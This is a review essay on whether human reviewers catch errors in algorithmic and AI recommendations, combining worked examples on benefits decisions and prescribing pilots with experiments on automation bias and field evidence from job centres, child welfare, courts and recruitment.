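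Reviewers can become too reluctant, however, and reliable software encourages this. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier work on "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking after a long period without bad consequences. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that this gap grows with each satisfactory use, because severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Their paper is a perspective piece and its curve is schematic, so an agency cannot use it to predict how quickly *s* will fall.

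Another approach is to send reviewers only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software proposes a set of answers, built to include the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains a single answer, the software decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, people who chose only from that set made more accurate decisions. If the benefits software referred 1,000 files containing 300 of its 500 errors, the same caseworker would fix 120 errors and add 21, leaving 401 across all files. The review would take about 167 hours instead of nearly 1,670. But nobody would check the other 200 errors, which the software made with high confidence.

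So far each error has counted the same, but wrongly stopping somebody's income is usually worse than wrongly paying it. If *C* is the harm from each error the reviewer fixes and *D* the harm from each error the reviewer adds, review reduces harm when

s·e·C > f·(1 − e)·D.

Suppose a wrongly stopped claim does five times as much harm as a wrongly paid one. A caseworker who overrides only recommendations to stop will restore payments to 200 people and create 285 overpayments. If each overpayment counts as one unit of harm, the review prevents 1,000 units and causes 285, so it is well worth having even though errors rise. But if the caseworker overrides only recommendations to pay, the review prevents 200 units and causes 1,425. These results depend heavily on the five-to-one weighting, which the agency would have to choose and defend.

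This analysis compares reviewing the software's decisions with leaving them unreviewed. If caseworkers deciding without the software would get only 4 percent of claims wrong, the agency would make 400 errors instead of 585 by not using it.

### What an override rate can hide

Agencies often know how many recommendations their staff override, because the software can count them. In the running example, staff overrode 485 recommendations, or 4.85 percent, but very different caseworkers could produce the same number.

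| Caseworker | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only wrong recommendations | 485 | 0 | 15 |
| Running example | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Overrides files at random | 24 | 461 | 937 |
| Overrides only correct recommendations | 0 | 485 | 985 |

The override rate equals s·e + f·(1 − e), where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, s is the share of wrong recommendations the caseworker overrides, and f is the share of correct ones the caseworker overrides. The override rate alone is not enough to work out these three figures. It can still show that checking was very poor if the agency knows roughly how often the software is wrong. If 500 recommendations were wrong and the caseworker overrode only 100 in total, at least 400 errors got through. But when the override rate is close to the error rate, as it is here, the caseworker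 could have caught almost any share of the errors.

The agency can tell these caseworkers apart by planting errors, which the EDPS recommends in its checklist. It might add 100 wrong recommendations and 100 correct ones to the queue. The caseworker in the running example would reject about 40 of the wrong ones and three of the correct ones. The caseworker who overrides only wrong recommendations would reject about 97 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones.

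That is enough to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one, but not to show whether the mediocre one does more good than harm. Three wrongful rejections in 100 are consistent with a true rate from under 1 percent to over 8 percent, a range that includes the break-even point of 2.1 percent. The agency would need about 1,400 files with correct recommendations to tell 3 percent from 2.1 percent with reasonable confidence. It therefore needs to plant many more correct recommendations than errors.

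The agency can answer that question with less work. When a claim can only be paid or stopped, review lowers the number of errors if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. The agency can therefore have experienced staff decide the 485 overridden claims again, without showing them the recommendation or the caseworker's decision. This takes about 81 hours at ten minutes per claim, and the agency doesn't need to know the software's error rate. In the running example, 200 of the 485 overrides, or 41 percent, would be right.

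The 300 errors that the caseworker approved are not among the overrides, so to estimate their number the agency would also have to re-decide a random sample of the 9,515 approvals. It could not rely on appeals, because people who are wrongly paid have no reason to appeal. Re-examining the overrides and sampling the approvals both assume that the second decision is correct.

### What a run of clean checks can prove

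Organisations also use human review to decide when software is safe enough to run with less review. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reported in October that the state had allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of how physician review changes in stages. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

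If the physicians check *n* independent prescriptions and find no faults, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the share of all prescriptions that are faulty is at most about 3/n, provided they would catch every fault. If a share *p* is faulty, the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − p)^n, and the limit is the value of *p* at which this chance equals 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the physicians catch only a share *s* of the faults, they are more likely to find nothing even when faults exist, and the limit rises to about 3/(n·s).

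| Checks with no fault found | Highest plausible fault rate if reviewers catch every fault | If they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.5% |

The middle row would fit another Utah pilot, in which a clinician reviews the first 250 requests to renew existing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The 40 percent detection rate comes from the benefits example, and physicians may be much better at spotting a bad acne prescription. Still, the difference is large. If the fault rate were 1.5 percent, 150 of 10,000 patients would receive faulty prescriptions despite a perfect record in the first 500 cases.

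A second physician would help in the first stage. If each catches 40 percent of the faults and they don't tend to miss the same ones, together they catch 64 percent, and the limit after 100 patients falls from 7.5 to 4.7 percent. However, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one physician at this stage. It also describes the later reviews as daily and then weekly, but according to the company, they are at least weekly and then monthly.

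These limits hold only if the physicians agree beforehand on what counts as a fault and catch subtle faults at the same rate as obvious ones. The cases must also be independent, which they are not if the same flaw affects a whole group of patients. The first 500 patients must resemble later ones, and the company must not change the AI in the meantime. If the first users mostly had mild, typical acne, their results would be weak evidence about people with an unusual skin condition.

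According to ABC News, Utah's conditions for moving to the next stage include 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The agreement rate is 100 percent minus the override rate, so it has the same weakness. A physician who approved every prescription without looking would produce 100 percent agreement, so careless review would make it easier for the AI to pass. The company has also said that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but that figure does not measure how many of the recommendations were right. Planting some wrong prescriptions in the physicians' queue would help here too.

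The requirement of no serious adverse events does not depend on physicians noticing prescribing mistakes, but 500 patients are too few to reliably detect rare harm. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 percent chance of seeing no such case among 500. Utah also limits the possible harm by restricting the AI to preapproved treatments and excluding oral medicines and severe acne. These limits probably protect patients more than the sample does, because once the AI prescribes directly, a physician who finds a mistake may be too late to stop that patient from using the medicine.

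A clean record is even harder to interpret when the number of checks is unknown. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, while medical practitioners were still authorising every request. In analyses that Doctronic supplied to the office, disagreements between clinicians and the AI ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". But the update did not include the number of renewals, so readers cannot tell whether the absence of incidents limits the rate of serious incidents to 3 percent or 0.03 percent. The office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

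## Controlled experiments on people checking algorithmic advice

The GDPR and the AI Act both rely on people to keep automated systems from discriminating. In 2023 a team led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this safeguard with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

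The team first had 528 members of the public play the part of applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes to simulate work, then received money and decided how much to pay back to simulate borrowing. The team used the results to train software that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly. The generic version was more accurate, at just over 91 percent compared with just under 85 percent for the fair one.

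Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one version. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The team also warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without advice, the professionals favoured women. The fair version removed this preference, while the generic version led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians. Yet neither version had much influence on individual choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias.

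Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred men or Germans chose more of them. This tendency was equally strong with and without the software, so human review added a second source of discrimination.

One weakness is that the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Because the generic version predicted performance better, resisting its discrimination could cost them money. Many employers create a similar incentive, but the result might have differed if the task had been to prevent discrimination.

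Thirteen of the professionals also took part in interviews and small workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They were happy for AI to analyse data but doubted that it could judge an interview. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In separate workshops, researchers and policymakers wanted organisations to monitor the outcomes of decisions instead of only checking that staff followed the rules. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

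### Deference and stereotypes in three Dutch studies

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested separately whether reviewers defer to software in general and whether they defer only when its advice fits a stereotype. They call the second tendency *selective adherence*.

Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Half learned that the score came from an algorithm, and half that it came from human experts. In the second and third studies, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one.

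The table gives the share of participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Study | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from experts | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

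Automation bias did not appear in any of the studies. The small differences in the first two could be due to chance, and the civil servants in the third were significantly less likely to follow an algorithm than to follow experts.

Selective adherence appeared only in the second study, and the evidence for it is weak. The difference in dismissal rates between the two surnames is statistically significant when testing only for the predicted direction (p = 0.04), but not when testing for either direction (p = 0.08). It also came mostly from people who believed the score was from human experts, of whom 12.9 percent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 6.2 percent the one with the Dutch surname. When the score came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could not rule out that this contrast was due to chance, but the study does not show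 that the algorithm made the bias worse.

The effect reversed in the third study, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used software that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the civil servants in the study mentioned the case when asked about algorithms in government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, though they accept that some may have given the answer that looked best, especially as the survey panel had links to the government. The date and the kind of participant both changed between the studies, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the scandal.

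These studies tested for automation bias narrowly, by measuring whether people trust an algorithm more than an equally confident expert. A reviewer who deferred to both would not have counted as biased. Few participants deferred to either, but the written evaluation that contradicted the score was right beside it on the screen, so the conflict was easy to notice. Participants also read that the score was 95 percent accurate, so those who ignored it were not necessarily catching an error.

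### Where this line of work began

Two experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in 2019 started much of the research on how people use risk scores in public decisions. In the first, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 online workers in the US each read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants. They estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Some workers also saw a software risk assessment. Green and Chen used records of defendants whom courts had released, so they knew what each one had gone on to do.

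The researchers scored every estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of 50 percent always scores 0.75.

| Who made the estimate | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the software's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
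| Software alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The software's estimates helped people, but only 24 percent of those who saw them outscored the software, so most would have done better to copy the estimates. The task was also very hard. About 30 percent of the released defendants in the full data broke the terms of their release, so answering "30 percent" every time would have scored about 0.79, roughly as well as people who had the software's help.

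People could not tell how accurate the software was on the cases they saw, and those who were more confident in their own estimates did worse. They also used the software differently depending on the defendant's race. When its estimate was higher than people would have given on their own, it influenced them 26 percent more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. They went above the software's estimate in 30 percent of predictions for black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. Further analysis suggested that this second difference came from features such as earlier arrests, which were more common among the black defendants. The software had already accounted for those features, so people were in effect counting them twice.

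In their second experiment, described in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the advice. They judged the results by three standards: people should predict more accurately with the software than without it, know when to rely on it, and treat groups equally. Almost every arrangement met the first standard, but none met the other two. According to the abstract of a NeurIPS talk on the work, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, seeing risk scores also made participants more averse to risk. A score can therefore change both how likely a reviewer thinks harm is and how much weight they give it.

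### People with AI against the better of the two alone

Green and Chen's pattern, in which advice improves people's decisions but leaves them worse than the software's, turned out to be common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference in average performance by the spread among participants. Researchers usually call a *g* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

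People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison matters more to an agency deciding whether to add a human check. In over 95 percent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the benefits caseworker does.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which both patterns appeared, with the same design and an AI that was 73 percent accurate in each task. People alone identified 55 percent of fake hotel reviews correctly and reached 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73 percent. At classifying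 photographs of birds, people alone reached 81 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

This poses a difficulty for laws on human oversight, since an agency is most likely to buy software that outperforms its staff. But these results are averages over very different experiments, and they mostly use measures such as accuracy, which counts every error equally.

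Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the figures, and checked 30 papers themselves at each step. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap between these and the first set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters did not measure how the AI did alone.

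Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across studies, but it suggests that the benefits agency might do better if the software checked the arithmetic and the caseworker read the doctor's letter than if both decided the whole claim.

People can question a language model, which they could not do with a risk score. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that the gap between a weak model and a much stronger one shrank sharply once people worked with them. It attributes the gains to people's skill at getting useful answers, checking them for errors and relying on them to the right degree, rather than to passive adoption. Averages are therefore a poor guide to what a particular reviewer will do.

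### Professionals and planted errors

Experimenters can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

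With these figures, we can replace the assumed detection rates in the benefits example with measured ones. The last column shows how often the suggestions would have to be wrong for a radiologist's review to produce fewer errors than accepting every suggestion unread.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Review helps if suggestions are wrong more than |
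|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% of the time |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% of the time |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% of the time |

Even very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the planted errors. They also disagreed with nearly 18 percent of the correct suggestions, which is why the last column is so high. Some of those disagreements may have been harmless differences of one category, so the column probably understates the value of their review.

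The radiologists deferred often, while the Dutch participants hardly did. One explanation, from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, is that people defer more in fields where they are used to reliable automation, such as aviation and healthcare. The difficulty of checking probably matters at least as much, since the Dutch participants could read the contrary evidence in a sentence and the radiologists had to find it in an image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. It also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below what they achieved unaided.

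Trials with language models have produced similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to a model with physicians who used conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did better by itself.

In a trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critically evaluating AI output. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with sound advice. The adjusted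 difference was 14 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the group given errors scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

The physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, so extreme time pressure doesn't explain the result. Using the advice was optional, though about 70 percent did use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

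Expertise seems to offer some protection against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among the more senior residents, though the sample was very small. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks resembling their own work, while many of the other nine used online workers with little reason to check carefully. However, the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise alone is not enough.

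### Which remedies worked

The best evidence for a remedy for automation bias comes from a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating from three other language models and a red, amber or green light. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

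The light probably worked by giving physicians new evidence about each case, like a second opinion, and not just by making them more suspicious. But Qazi and colleagues tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so the benefit could have come from either. They also measured the quality of reasoning across all six cases, not the number of errors caught. The light requires running three more models on each case, and it adds a new risk, because a green light will make a mistake more convincing if all the models share it.

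*Explanations* have a weaker record. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 update links explanations to a greater improvement over people working alone, but that could be because people follow good advice more often, and it doesn't show that they reject more bad advice. Green and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* both warn that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the Commission's experiment, everyone who received advice also saw how the software had weighed each characteristic, and the generic version still shifted their choices towards men.

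Reviewers could also *judge a case before seeing the advice*, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests for some cases. In Green and Chen's first experiment, 156 people explained how they had used the software's estimate. The 79 who started from it and the 58 who formed their own view first both scored 0.79 on average. The ten who simply followed the software scored 0.81, and the nine who ignored it scored 0.77. People chose their own method, so this is not a proper test, but it gives no sign that judging first helped. Judging first also means the software saves little time, because the reviewer has to do the full work on every case.

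*Training* remains largely untested in these experiments. All the physicians in both trials with planted errors had taken an AI course, so neither trial can show whether the course helped. In the 2025 trial, physicians could still be misled by the errors after 20 hours of training, which is a concern for any agency that plans to satisfy the AI Act with a course lasting a few hours.

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) tried to create accountability pressure with money in an experiment on bail decisions. Participants could earn more by being accurate or by avoiding particular kinds of error. Neither incentive made them more responsive to a machine's advice, but paying them to follow the advice did. If the benefits agency sets targets for speed or for agreement with the software, it may therefore get agreement without better decisions.

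The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. These experiments don't establish how much a real forum would help, because a cash bonus is a poor substitute for having to justify a decision to a tribunal. In the third Dutch study, civil servants followed the algorithm less after a public scandal, which suggests that accountability may help. However, they had become warier of algorithms generally, and that wariness leads reviewers to reject good advice as well as bad.

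Making corrections easier looks more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. This is a reason not to require more paperwork for an override than for an approval, although reviewers could then make more mistaken overrides too.

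*Seeded errors* are a well-established way to measure reviewers, but the trials described here did not test whether these errors keep reviewers alert. Dratsch and colleagues built trust by starting with ten correct suggestions. An agency could instead plant several errors among a new caseworker's first files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that early experience of a system strongly shapes how people use it later. Caseworkers would spend time on fictional claims, though, and might become too suspicious of real ones.

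### From a short experiment to a job

Many of these tasks were short. The median participant in Green and Chen's first experiment finished in 12 minutes, which leaves less than 30 seconds for each defendant. The Commission's professionals made 12 choices, while a caseworker makes thousands and could come to trust the software more or less along the way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect deference to grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well, and call for experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for designing them.

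The error rates were artificial too. Half of the recommendations were wrong for physicians who received planted errors, and 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong in the main part of the mammogram experiment. In the benefits example, the software is wrong 5 or 6 percent of the time. Reviewers may learn to be careless with software that reliable and catch a smaller share of its errors.

Low stakes could skew the results in the opposite direction. Nobody lost a job or received the wrong treatment because of a bad answer, and the Commission's hiring professionals earned about €6 on average. A physician with a real patient might be more careful, and could order another test or ask a colleague. But real stakes can also make reviewers defer to the software, if they expect more blame for wrongly overriding it than for agreeing with it.

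The experiments also did not involve an employer. The Commission's professionals took part through an online panel, without a manager who had bought the software or other work waiting. In the interviews, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Staff might therefore follow a discriminatory system more often than they did in the experiment if their employer wanted them to use it, and less often if their employer rewarded them for catching discrimination.

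## Records and fieldwork from systems in use

Polish job centres are a well-documented example of human review. From 2014 to 2019 they used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Caseworkers could reject the profile the software proposed, but they seldom did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that caseworkers changed just under 1 percent of profiles. Putri and Syahrina (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, put the figure at under 4 percent.

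### Why Polish caseworkers seldom disagreed

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study local job centres that used a profiling algorithm. They found that even caseworkers who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed.

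*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the workplace. The study identifies four types of factor that shaped oversight in Poland: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

The Ministry of Labour introduced the job centres' software as an advisory tool but also wanted local offices to decide in a more standard way, so caseworkers had reason to doubt that the ministry welcomed disagreement with the software. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In many offices the software's result in effect became the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment. Individual caseworkers also differed in how they handled responsibility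 for the decision.

The software made it easier for caseworkers to accept a proposed profile than to reject it. It used 24 pieces of information, eight from the person's registration and 16 from an interview. It gave points for the answers, combined them with a formula that caseworkers could not see, and proposed a profile. Caseworkers had to give a reason only if they rejected the profile. The interview also left little room for detail. When someone described the main obstacle to finding work, for example, the caseworker had to choose one of 22 listed answers.

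Some caseworkers avoided the override button by changing the answers they entered until the software proposed the profile they wanted. The records would then show agreement with the software, although the caseworker had decided the result. The true rate of disagreement was therefore higher than the official one, by an unknown amount. To estimate the true rate, an auditor would need a log of every edited answer as well as every override.

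It is also hard to say which overrides were right, because nobody had established which profile best served which person. The law required help appropriate to each person's needs, but the ministry adjusted the formula to put about 60 percent of people in the middle profile and 20 percent in each of the others, and later changed those targets to 70 and 15 percent. The third profile offered very little help, so moving someone out of it might have met the law's requirement better than the software's assignment did.

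Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 field studies of how automation changed officials' discretion, and concluded that the effect depended largely on the type of decision. Sorting job seekers into categories is repetitive and easy to standardise, so officials in employment services lost the most discretion. The Swedish evidence fits this. Officials there formally made the final decision, but their employer strongly restricted departures from the algorithm, and they described themselves as operators of the system.

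Portugal fits less well, because its employment staff did the same kind of work but kept much of their discretion. This was partly because the system was immature and relied on data from 2009 and 2010. Staff sometimes accepted a result only to justify a decision or to comply with a requirement. This suggests that the quality of the software and the rules around it matter at least as much as the sector. Thirteen of the review's 21 studies concern welfare and public health, and its conclusions about policing and courts rest on one study each.

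### How Allegheny County's staff caught faulty scores

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with their software far more often. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county investigates. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the software labels the investigation mandatory, but a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

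A technical fault then created an unplanned test. Some of the data reached the model as zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. They used 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding those on which workers had no choice.

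The workers used the software but did not follow it blindly. They investigated 58 percent of the calls that the corrected model would label mandatory before the launch, and 71 percent afterwards. They declined to investigate 34 percent of all the calls that carried the mandatory label, and 43 percent of those that carried it by mistake. Because the 34 percent figure includes the mistaken labels, the difference between correctly and mistakenly labelled calls is slightly larger than these figures show.

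The workers were better at noticing danger that the software had missed than at dismissing false alarms. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. When the displayed score was too high, they clearly tended to correct it only at the top of the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged these decisions in two ways. They first checked whether workers' choices matched the corrected score more closely than the displayed one, and found that they did. But the corrected score is still only a prediction. It can include information that emerged after the call, such as a change in who the county believed had harmed the child, though the researchers thought this had little effect.

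The second was what happened after an investigation. Among investigated families in the same 11 to 15 range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15 percent of the others. This evidence is stronger because it comes from someone who visited the family. But it covers only families that call workers chose to investigate, so it can't show how many dismissed calls concerned children in danger.

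Unlike the Polish caseworkers, these workers heard the call, could look up the county's original records, and had time to do so. When the model received a zero for a family's history, the real history was still on file. Many of the workers had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after the software is introduced will have the same skill. The question matters for any agency that expects its software to reduce the need for experienced people.

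Research on child protection suggests that staff and software can each reduce racial disparities that the other would produce alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) concerns Allegheny workers whose decisions were less racially unequal than the software's would have been. In a field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), showing staff a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores, possibly because a low score led staff to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

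### Judges who overruled the score

American judges also often depart from risk scores, but with worse results in several places. Kentucky introduced a pretrial risk tool as a bail reform, hoping judges would release more defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges ignored the tool's recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The racial gap in releases grew, and the total number of releases did not rise.

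Unequal treatment of similar defendants by individual judges explains only part of this gap. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as a second cause. If a tool recommends leniency and the judges who follow it mostly see white defendants, the gap can grow even if every judge treats the defendants in their own court equally.

Virginia gave judges a risk score for sentencing that was intended to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a study of the score by Stevenson and Doleac. When judges departed from the advice, they tended to be lenient towards some groups, depending on age, employment and marital status, but Black defendants received longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but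 slightly increased reoffending. The score's influence also declined over time, the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias.

Judges may sometimes be right to depart from the score. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70 percent of the time. Their rates of wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. Always following the recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did, so some of the 30 percent of decisions that departed from them were probably improvements.

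A study by Angelova and colleagues helps explain why some judges improve on the algorithm and others don't. The researchers collected facts the algorithm had not used from case reports and examined how 62 judges responded to them. Judges who outperformed the algorithm were much less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. Judges who did worse were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. The judges who outperformed the algorithm seem to have been better at choosing which extra information to use, but this is only suggestive because the study covered so few judges.

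Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not show judges relying too much on software. That seems right for judges, but it would be a mistake to extend it to all court staff. Putri and Syahrina describe a Dutch study of paralegals who prepared cases with an automated system. The paralegals correctly predicted the judge's decision 67 percent of the time without the system, but only 48 percent of the time with it. Judges' decisions are not always correct, but a fall of 19 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the review's description of this system as mainly enabling discretion.

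### Recruiters who chose when to use the system

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares people, software and a combination of the two at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and invite suitable people to apply for jobs. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025.

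They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a result of 1 means equal chances. To measure the AI alone, they assumed Jobindex contacted the highest-ranked candidates without asking a recruiter.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |

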